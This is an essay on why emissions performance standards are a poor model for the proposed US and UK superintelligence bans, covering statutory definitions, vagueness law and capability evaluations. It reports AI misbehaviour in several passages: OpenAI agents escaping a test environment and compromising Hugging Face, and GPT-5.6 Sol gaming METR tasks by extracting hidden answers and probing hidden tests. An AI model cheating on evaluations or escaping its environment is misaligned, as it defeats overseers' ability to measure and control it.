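# Why emissions performance standards are a poor model for banning superintelligence

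## How an emissions limit works and what a superintelligence ban would prohibit

An emissions performance standard legally limits how much of a pollutant a source, such as a power station or a vehicle, may release. The regulator sets the limit, and the operator chooses how to stay under it. Superintelligence usually means an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Since October 2025, a broad campaign has asked governments to ban its development, and in September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would do so.

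Such a ban could name the forbidden result and leave AI developers free to do anything short of it, which is roughly how emissions law treats a power station. Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed that a superintelligence ban should copy an emissions limit. But both bills define their target at least partly by what a system can do or bring about, and politicians defend outcome-based AI rules with largely the same arguments that regulators have long made for emissions limits.

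### Three places where a rule can intervene

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into the stages of planning, acting and output. Output includes both the goods the firm sells and its side effects on everyone else, such as dirty air or injured workers. On the paper's account, all regulation ultimately aims to change those side effects, but different kinds of rule apply at different stages.

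A performance standard applies at the output stage. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports that regulators and researchers at a workshop in Washington agreed to define it as a rule that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the regulated party. A loose standard might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The loose standard leaves the railway and the inspector more room to disagree about whether the railway has complied.

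An input-based rule applies earlier, while the firm is acting, and limits the materials, equipment or, for AI, computing power that go into the activity. Coglianese and Lazer's own category for this stage is technology-based regulation, which prescribes equipment or steps to follow. A law that caps the sulphur content of coal is an input-based rule, and so is one that requires a particular filter on every boiler. The inspector checks the fuel or the equipment and doesn't need to measure what leaves the chimney.

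A management-based rule applies at the planning stage, requiring a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and document what it does. Coglianese and Lazer's main example comes from food safety, where the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors in 1996 to draw up hazard plans. The processor charts every stage of production, identifies the points where it can control contamination, and sets a critical limit for each. It also decides how often to check those limits and what to do after a breach. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the firm does not need their approval before it starts. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that such rules suit industries in which firms differ widely and the regulator cannot easily monitor outputs.

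Actual laws mix the three kinds of rule. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators adopted a management-based rule for chemical plants. It requires planning only from firms that exceed an input threshold, meaning they use more than a specified quantity of a listed chemical. Both superintelligence bills combine kinds of rule in a similar way.

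### A coal-fired unit under its limit

Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set performance standards for new industrial sources of air pollution. The table lists the parts of one of these standards, the sulphur dioxide limit that EPA adopted in 2012 for new coal-fired generating units (Code of Federal Regulations, Title 40, Part 60, Subpart Da).

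| Part of the limit | Coal-fired unit whose construction began after 3 May 2011 |
|---|---|
| Regulated quantity | Sulphur dioxide leaving the stack, per megawatt-hour of gross energy output |
| Number | 1.0 pound per megawatt-hour (or, as alternatives, 1.2 pounds per net megawatt-hour or 97% removal) |
| Averaging period | 30 successive boiler operating days, meaning days on which the boiler burns any fuel |
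| Test method | Continuous monitors, with periodic checks against EPA's reference methods |
| Reports | Written reports every six months, or electronic reports every quarter |
| Consequence of an excess | Operation in violation of the standard is unlawful, and EPA can order compliance and seek penalties |

Suppose a 500-megawatt unit runs at full power around the clock. It produces 12,000 megawatt-hours a day, or 360,000 over 30 days, so the limit allows it to emit 360,000 pounds (180 US tons) of sulphur dioxide in that period. The operator may meet the limit with low-sulphur coal, a scrubber that washes the gas in limestone slurry, a more efficient boiler, or some combination. Section 111 generally bars EPA from requiring a particular method.

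Suppose the unit normally emits 0.9 pounds per megawatt-hour, and a scrubber fault raises that to 2.0 for a day. The 30-day average rises to about 0.94, which is still legal. A second bad day in the same period raises the average to 0.97, and a third raises it to 1.01, which is a violation. The operator can see the average rising and has a couple of days to repair the scrubber or reduce output. If the repair comes late, the plant emits a few extra tons of gas and the operator faces a dispute with the regulator.

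As Congress required, EPA based the figure of 1.0 on the best system of emission reduction that had been adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account, rather than on how much sulphur dioxide people can safely breathe. Participants in a workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarised separated standards based on a judgement about acceptable risk from standards based on what known technology can achieve, a distinction that Coglianese and Lazer's framework does not make. The coal limit is the second kind, and EPA could write it because scrubbers already existed and engineers knew how well they worked.

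### The stack reading and the illness

Sulphur dioxide irritates the airways and helps to form fine particles in the atmosphere that aggravate heart and lung disease. The limit is meant to reduce these illnesses, but a monitor in a power station's stack can't detect an asthma attack forty miles downwind, and a doctor could hardly tell which unit's gas provoked it. So the law regulates a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Coglianese and Lazer allowed for this in a footnote, which says that performance standards incorporate social outputs "or proxies for them".

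Some standards are set close to the rule's purpose, while others rely on a more distant proxy. A water regulator can limit what a factory discharges or set a standard for the quality of the river. An aviation regulator can require that aircraft not injure people in crashes, or only that they have enough engine power to climb quickly. Coglianese and colleagues noted that a rule stated close to the goal gives firms more freedom. The regulator must also establish more to show that a firm has broken such a rule.

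Regulating the gas in place of the illness works under three conditions.

An emissions limit first requires an output that someone can measure continuously while the source operates. Workshop participants contrasted a smokestack, where a monitor can verify performance, with fires, oil tanker spills and nuclear accidents, where the regulator must rely on a prediction. In section 111, Congress allowed EPA to prescribe equipment or working practices instead of a performance standard where measurement is not practicable for a class of sources.

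The second condition is that harm grows with the amount emitted. A unit at 1.05 pounds does slightly more damage than a unit at 1.0, and every ton that a scrubber removes does some good. The function that links exposure to harm is called a dose-response relation. Coglianese and colleagues conceded that regulators sometimes understand it poorly even for ordinary pollutants, which makes it hard to find the best threshold. But an error in the threshold causes some excess illness or wastes some money, and the regulator can revise the number.

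The third is time to correct. Averaging over 30 days makes sense only if the world on day 31 is much like the world on day one. For rarer and larger dangers, some workshop participants wanted indicators set well below the level of the final harm, so that the regulator could step in early. Their example was how many times a year a nuclear plant shuts down. A shutdown endangers nobody, but a plant that keeps shutting down may have a problem.

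### The proposed ban

The best-known short version of the proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an essay by a Labour Party supporter of an international prohibition, sketched how Britain might put such a policy into law. Parliament would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and set up a regime to monitor development. The regulator, probably the government's AI Security Institute, would oversee only the most powerful systems.

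The Statement's two conditions have no counterpart in the coal rule. A power station that stays under 1.0 pound may run for as long as its owner likes, without further need to convince anyone. Under the Statement, the activity stays unlawful until scientists agree and the public accepts it, so lifting the prohibition depends on a change in knowledge and opinion rather than a measurement of any particular system. Coglianese and colleagues recorded a related question about whether government must wait until a danger is obvious before it acts. Emissions law mostly lets a plant operate within a limit that the regulator has had to justify, while the Statement puts the burden on those who want to build.

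The American bill has no such exit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on the most advanced AI systems, and a new federal department that would have to approve those systems before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. In the terms above, the ban forbids a result, while the pause depends on an input, training compute, which is the computation used to train a model. The House bill sets the threshold for the pause at 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department would also write safety rules, which could be of any kind.

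ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaign group drafted the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill defines superintelligence by its outcomes, specifically by a capability to cause serious damage to national security. This bill, too, would regulate inputs, by giving ministers powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

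When either prohibition is compared with the coal rule, the illness is easier to match than the stack reading. It corresponds to the event the sponsors fear, in which people and their governments lose the ability to control what an AI system does, with consequences up to the destruction of humanity. Training compute is measurable, but it corresponds to the coal going into the boiler, not to what leaves the stack. Incidents are also measurable, but an incident is more like a case of illness than an emissions reading, because the harm has already occurred. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes one such incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

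That leaves the capability evaluation, a set of tests meant to show what a system can do. A test score lies between the inputs and the harm, as the gas does, but the score injures nobody by itself. It is also evidence about what the system could do later, in circumstances the testers may not have tried. An evaluation is therefore more like the computer simulation of a reactor accident than a reading from a monitor in the smokestack.

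### Where the two bills stand

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and that neither has become law. The Associated Press considered them unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. After the November elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats would hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders has said that he will revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Ending debate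 in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats would have, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI, could veto any bill that passed.

The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher briefly make the case for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government declined. The second reading was set for 13 November, but bills of this type rarely pass without ministers' support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted that the government had not ruled out narrower measures on national security.

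On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 in 2027. The four guardrails listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none of them prohibits a class of system.

### The case for regulating outcomes

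Support for outcome-based rules predates the debate over superintelligence and does not depend on it. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 told US agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, and his successor kept the order in force. When the House of Lords debated a general AI bill in March 2024, its sponsor asked for law that was "principles-based and outcomes-focused" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The British government also leans towards regulating outcomes. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that for nearly all AI the rules should apply "at the point of use" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

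Performance standards are attractive largely because they are flexible. Firms usually know more than officials do about their own processes, and Coglianese and colleagues observed that a performance standard lets firms look for the cheapest way to comply. An AI developer under such a rule might train narrower systems or avoid giving its systems the ability to act without supervision, and lawmakers would not have to anticipate which it would choose.

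Neutrality between technologies matters even more in a field that changes this fast. A limit of 10^25 operations reflects how developers build large models now. If someone reached the same capability with a tenth of the computation, the new system would fall outside a rule on compute but still be subject to a rule on capability. Sanders and Casar evidently expected something like this, because their bill has the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

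An outcome-based rule can also leave harmless work alone. A model that predicts protein shapes could use a lot of computing power without coming close to superintelligence, yet the House bill's pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning it once it crossed the threshold. That advantage depends on where the drafter puts the line. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If that is right, the outcome-based rule would burden ordinary work too.

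These advantages are real, and a drafter should not give them up lightly, but the evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests. Several of the officials and scholars at the 2002 workshop thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations, but acknowledged that almost nobody had tested this. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still found the supporting reasons largely theoretical. He warned that such rules can work poorly, or create problems of their own, when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

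OpenAI has described a policy closer to an emissions limit than either bill. TechRadar contrasts Sanders's permanent ban with the company's idea of raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. Section 111 works in much the same way, because EPA bases the limit on the best control system that has been demonstrated. For sulphur dioxide, that system is a scrubber with a known removal rate. For AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A regulator who wanted to set an AI limit the way EPA does would have no demonstrated control system to base it on.

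## Writing a definition that can be tested

A ban needs a definition that lets an inspector decide whether the law forbids a particular AI system. For an emissions limit, this is easy. The limit of 1.0 pound of sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour applies to a molecule with one sulphur atom and two oxygen atoms, so operators can't dispute which gas counts. The rule uses gross output, which includes the electricity that the plant itself uses. Two inspectors with the same monitor records should calculate the same average unless one makes a mistake.

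Lawyers argue about words in emissions law, but often about which plants a rule covers. The US Supreme Court case *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007) concerned a company that had replaced tubes in old coal-fired units so that they could run longer each day. The units could then emit more gas per year but no more per hour, and the parties disagreed about whether the work was a "modification" that needed a permit. They did not dispute what the pollutants were, whereas a superintelligence ban first raises a dispute over what "superintelligence" means.

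### How the sponsors worded their bills

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar released on 3 September 2026, sets out two alternative tests. A system meets the first if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans at cognitive work in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

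The sponsors were not yet using one definition consistently. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office, issued the same day, that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" but not to systems that match it. The statement also describes a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Under the summary, the new federal agency would only supervise the removal of such abilities.

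The wording was narrower by 23 September. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that could "destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the same words. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself similarly, but with "domains or tasks" instead of "domains".

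These edits change what the ban would cover. Removing the word "match" excludes a machine exactly as good as a person, which the first wording covered. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. "Most domains" is also a higher bar than "a broad range", since twelve domains out of thirty might be a broad range but can't be most of them. And a system that could spread enough false information to undermine a government, but not overthrow it, no longer matches the example. The release doesn't mention modification either, but press releases leave out details, so the omission is weak evidence that the sponsors gave up the idea.

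According to Mondaq (2026), the British bill instead defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The definition doesn't mention intelligence, but it requires the damage to result from the system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they carry out their functions.

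A drafter would want each definition to answer the same five questions. For the American wordings, the table covers the test of cognitive performance.

| Question | US summary, 3 September | US press release, 23 September | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which domains? | Cognitive ones, with no list | Cognitive ones, with no list | Overcoming the authorities |
| Compared with which humans? | No answer | No answer | None; the comparison is with the authorities' defences |
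| How many tasks? | "A broad range" | "Most domains" | Any number, if the damage would be serious |
| With what tools? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| As trained or after modification? | Both, if the modification is easy | No answer | No explicit answer, though "can cause" might include both |

"Human cognitive performance" could refer to a typical adult, an experienced professional, the best person alive at each task, or a whole research institute working together. The drafter has to decide which one is meant and whether the humans in the comparison can use a computer.

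The definition has to specify who is responsible when someone adds tools to a model or modifies it. A developer might train a model that only answers questions, and a customer might then connect it to software that lets it browse the internet and work unattended for days. If the combination qualifies as a superintelligence, the developer, the customer or both could be considered to have built it. If the definition also covers models that can "easily" be given tools or modified until they qualify, it has to specify a limit on the money, time or skill required.

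The definition also has to specify whether a "system" is a single agent or a group of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face involved over a thousand OpenAI agents coordinating with one another. An inspector who tests one agent may find nothing remarkable, even though the group does things that no single agent could. Emissions law avoids this ambiguity by naming the boiler or turbine the limit applies to.

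The British wording avoids most of these problems because it doesn't compare minds, but it creates others. It might cover a program that could do nothing except seize the controls of the electricity grid and lock the authorities out, although nobody would call that program superintelligent. It might also miss a system that outperformed every scientist alive but had no means of interfering with the state. Whether a system is banned also depends on how well the authorities defend themselves. If a ministry replaces its insecure computers, a system that could have subverted it last year may become legal without any change to its code. A power station's measured emissions, by contrast, don't depend on how well asthma is treated.

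### A system with uneven abilities

An inspector could not apply the phrase "most domains" just by counting. Suppose, for example, that a developer tests a hypothetical AI system in six domains, where 100 is the average score of a panel of experienced professionals.

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 |
| Programming | 250 |
| Biology and chemistry | 160 |
| Negotiating | 80 |
| Picking up a new job from experience | 60 |
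| Running a project over several months | 50 |

A system could be far better than professionals in half the domains tested and clearly worse in the other half. Whether it "exceeds human cognitive performance" would then depend on how the inspector combines the scores.

| Method | Result | Above humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six scores | 150 | Yes |
| Same average, with no credit for anything above 100 | 82 | No |
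| Average weighted by the time people spend on each kind of work | 90 | No |
| Number of domains above 100 | 3 of 6 | No, if the test is "most" |
| Same count, with programming split into writing software and finding security flaws | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Same count, after testers add note-keeping software that raises the project score to 105 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Same count, against typical adults instead of professionals | 4 of 6 | Yes |

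The third row assumes people spend 5% of their working time on each of the first three domains, 25% on running projects and 30% on each of the other two. The fifth row assumes the system scores above 100 on both halves of programming. The last row assumes typical adults would score 45 at running a project and would negotiate and learn a job about as well as the professionals.

Each method is defensible. Someone who worries about the system taking over research would care about the first three scores and might favour the plain average. Someone who thinks an AI can't take power without carrying out a plan for months would see little danger yet in the 50. More careful testing can't settle this, because the disagreement is about which abilities matter, and the statute doesn't specify them. Sulphur dioxide from two boilers can be added up in pounds, but scores in mathematics and negotiation have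 no common unit, so any total contains a judgement about what each is worth.

Another condition can remove some of the ambiguity. An earlier American bill, S. 2938 of 2025, combines superhuman cognitive performance with long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket. If the law required both, the hypothetical system's low score for running a project would probably keep it outside the definition, however high its average. But the law would then also need a numerical threshold for "long-term".

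A drafter could also write every choice into the law. The definition might cover any system that outscores the average experienced professional in at least eight of ten listed tests, with any tools on general sale, before or after further training that costs up to $1 million. Two inspectors would then mostly agree on which systems it covers. But the law would prohibit a profile of test results that somebody thought a fair proxy for superintelligence, rather than superintelligence itself, and a threshold of eight would be no better justified than seven or nine. A developer could lawfully build a system that passed seven of the tests by a huge margin and narrowly failed the rest. A precise sulphur dioxide rule has much less of this problem, because the gas it names is also the gas that does the damage.

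### Forbidding the catastrophe or the ability to cause it

Some calls for a ban define the forbidden system by its eventual effect, for example as AI that leads to human extinction. Such a law would be unenforceable, because the developer would break no rule until the extinction happened, and no court would then exist to convict anyone. Lesser disasters raise the same problem. A ban that took effect only once an AI system had made the authorities ineffective would depend on those same authorities to enforce it.

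For this reason, laws against serious harms often apply before the harm occurs. European data protection law allows regulators to fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data. International nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium instead of waiting to see whether a state makes a bomb.

Both bills avoid this mistake by describing an ability. The American wording covers a system with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity, and the British wording covers one that "can cause" serious damage. A system can have an ability for months before using it, or never use it, so in principle either ban could apply on the day a developer finishes training a system, or during the training.

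But part of the objection still holds, because it would be hard to prove that a system meets the definition. Under the American bill's second test, a prosecutor would have to show that a system could have overthrown a government that is still in power. Only an actual overthrow would prove this conclusively, and the law exists to prevent one. Given any weaker evidence, the defence could argue that the system would have failed. The British definition has the same weakness.

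The first American test, on cognitive performance, is easier to apply early, since a tester can compare an AI system with people at mathematics or negotiation without endangering anyone. But it is further from the harm the ban is meant to prevent, so a drafter has to choose, as is usual with performance standards, between a rule close to its purpose and a more distant proxy.

### Broad words and prison

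The sponsors' own language lends some support to Reason's complaint that the American ban would reach AI already in use. In remarks published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, Casar described today's models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and said that Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". Together, the two statements amount to a call to ban existing products. But the bill's definition doesn't mention control, and Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. Still, a company reading "most domains" could not be sure that its current model was safe from prosecution because, as with the invented system above, the result depends on a choice that the bill leaves open.

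Critics can add that there is no agreed test to resolve the doubt. None of the definitions refers to one, and according to Mondaq, even artificial intelligence has no universally accepted definition. S. 2938, as described on Congress.wiki, addresses this gap with a federal testing programme meant to give Congress data first, so that regulatory decisions rest on "empirical testing".

The usual reply is that legislatures often enact broad terms and leave an agency or the courts to make them specific. Emissions law works this way, since EPA had to turn the phrase "best system of emission reduction" into a number. Even crimes that carry prison sentences can be defined broadly. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, now punishable by up to ten years in prison, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the offence was too vague.

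The sponsors of the American ban want heavier penalties than that. Their summary proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid and not to invite arbitrary enforcement.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined ordinary case of each crime, with no measure of how much risk was enough. Judges applying a superintelligence ban would also lack such a measure, and if the system had not yet harmed anyone, they would have to do something like estimating the risk in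 an imagined case. *Johnson* doesn't settle whether courts would strike down such a ban, because the court also said that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a qualitative standard to real conduct, and an AI company on trial would have built a real system.

Antitrust is a poor precedent for another reason, which is that judges had more than a century to define "restraint of trade" through disputes about price-fixing and mergers, and the economy survived their errors. If the sponsors are right about superintelligence, there might be no second case after the first clear violation. Courts would have to work out what the ban covers from near misses, and developers would have to guess in the meantime.

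Delegation to an agency is more promising. A power station manager who knowingly violates an emissions standard can go to prison for up to five years, and vagueness is rarely a problem because the charge is that the plant exceeded a published number. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances, making its manufacture a crime. The Court upheld it because Congress had set conditions for using that power.

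A drafter who wants this arrangement should say so expressly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, but they can still give effect to a clear grant of authority to define a term. The tasks that Sanders and Casar listed for their new agency in September include monitoring AI systems and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, but not writing a test for superintelligence. S. 2938 has a more cautious mechanism for its own term, "advanced artificial intelligence system". The Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition by rule, but Congress Docket reports that Congress must approve it. Requiring approval is slow, but it means elected legislators would vote on the definition that determines who can go to prison.

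A requirement of intent could also narrow the offence. The American summary would penalise anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibition, and an attempt normally requires a purpose. A laboratory that announces it is building superintelligence would struggle to argue that the word is unclear. A laboratory that trains a large model for other reasons, and finds it far more capable than expected, has a much better defence, even though its system may be just as dangerous.

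British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires clearly defined offences, but the Act would remain in force. A British drafter therefore has more freedom to use broad words, but a developer still can't comply with a limit if it can't tell where the limit is.

The safer course for either country is to use the general definition to justify civil orders, such as an order to stop training a suspect system, and to reserve prison for violations of a specific test that the regulator has already published. The American bill would partly cover the gap while the regulator writes the test because, according to Stan, its pause on advanced AI would start at once and last until the new department has enough staff and has set clear rules.

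## Measuring whether the line has been crossed

Once a ban defines what it prohibits, someone has to measure AI systems against that definition. For a coal-fired unit, US law specifies what the operator must sample, how often, and how much error the instruments may have. The closest equivalent for AI is the capability evaluation, which differs from a smokestack measurement at almost every step.

### From the stack to the hourly average

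The rules for the instruments are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which EPA wrote for its acid rain programme and which covers most large coal-fired units. Each plant measures its own emissions, using equipment that the owner or operator has to install and keep running. For sulphur dioxide, eCFR's *General operating requirements*, the core section of Part 75, requires one instrument to measure the concentration of the gas in parts per million and another to measure the flow of exhaust. A computer combines the two readings into pounds of sulphur dioxide per hour.

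The 500-megawatt unit described earlier might show 39 parts per million in a flow of 70 million cubic feet an hour. The conversion factor is 1.66 × 10^-7 pounds per cubic foot for each part per million, so the unit emits about 453 pounds an hour. Dividing by 500 megawatts gives 0.9 pounds per megawatt-hour, which is under the limit of 1.0.

The instruments must work whenever the unit burns fuel, except during calibration, maintenance, repair and similar interruptions. Each one samples, analyses and records at least once every 15 minutes, and the computer averages the readings for each hour. A unit that runs continuously for 30 days therefore produces roughly 2,880 concentration readings. If an hour has too few readings, the operator must fill in a value by a set procedure.

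Appendix A to Part 75 requires operators to choose a measuring range that keeps most readings between 20% and 80% of full scale where practicable. Noise can hide the signal near the bottom of the scale, and above the top the instrument can't distinguish a small excess from a large one.

The operator also has to show that the instruments are accurate. These are the main checks for a sulphur dioxide monitor:

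| Check | How often | What the operator compares | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error test | Daily | Readings of two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and one high | 2.5% of span at certification; above 5% in daily use, the data stop counting as valid |
| Linearity check | Quarterly | Readings of a low, a middle and a high gas | 5% of each gas's known concentration |
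| Relative accuracy test audit | Every six months, or yearly after a good result | At least nine pairs of readings, one from the monitor and one from EPA's reference method | 10% |

Span is roughly the highest concentration the operator expects, plus a margin. The gas for the first two checks comes in cylinders, and the supplier certifies its concentration against national standards. For the third check, a testing team brings separate equipment and samples the real exhaust while the monitor runs.

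Suppose the reference method averages 40 parts per million over nine runs and the monitor averages 39. The rule adds an allowance for scatter between runs (perhaps 0.6) to the difference of 1.0 and divides the total by 40. The error is 4%, so the monitor passes. But the difference is larger than the allowance, which suggests that the monitor reads consistently low, so the operator must multiply later readings by about 1.026.

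### The same steps for an AI system

Testers measure an AI system's capability by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes, because no probe can read capability directly. One of the most developed measures comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

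METR first tries a new model on a small set of tasks and adjusts the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results. This typically takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't promise to test every model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published value. A law could require developers to submit their models and pay for more testers, but each result would still apply only to one version of a model with one set of tools. The next result might also be months away, while emissions readings can be 15 minutes apart.

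METR's nearest equivalent to a cylinder of known gas is the time people take to complete its tasks. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, but it relies on estimates for some of the others. In a March note, METR (2026) tentatively suggested that correcting errors in these times could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

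Capability testing also has no counterpart to EPA's reference method, which shows which analyser is wrong when two give different readings of the gas in a stack. Two sets of tasks may give different results for the same model and both be correct. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

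The errors are also much larger. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350. If a stack monitor had the same proportional error, a reading of 0.9 pounds would mean the true figure was probably between 0.4 and 1.9. In a January note, METR said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. That is sensible advice for researchers, but enforcing a legal limit requires deciding whether each model is above or below it.

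Since 8 May 2026, METR's page has also carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In Appendix A's terms, the best models have reached the top of the scale.

### Results that depend on the set-up

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

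| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. If a law had set the limit at 50 hours, the model would have been legal by the first method and illegal by the other two. METR's usual method makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the task. A regulator worried about loss of control might reasonably count the cheating, because a system that gets around a test environment has shown an ability relevant to that risk. A regulator measuring sulphur dioxide doesn't face this choice, because how the gas got into the stack doesn't change how much of it counts.

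METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A power station also supplies its own data, but EPA can send someone to check it at the stack with a second instrument.

The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and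 condenses long histories. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness.

Both scores are valid, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. But a law with a limit of 80% would need to specify the harness, or Astra would be both above and below the limit. People also mix up the two kinds of result. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

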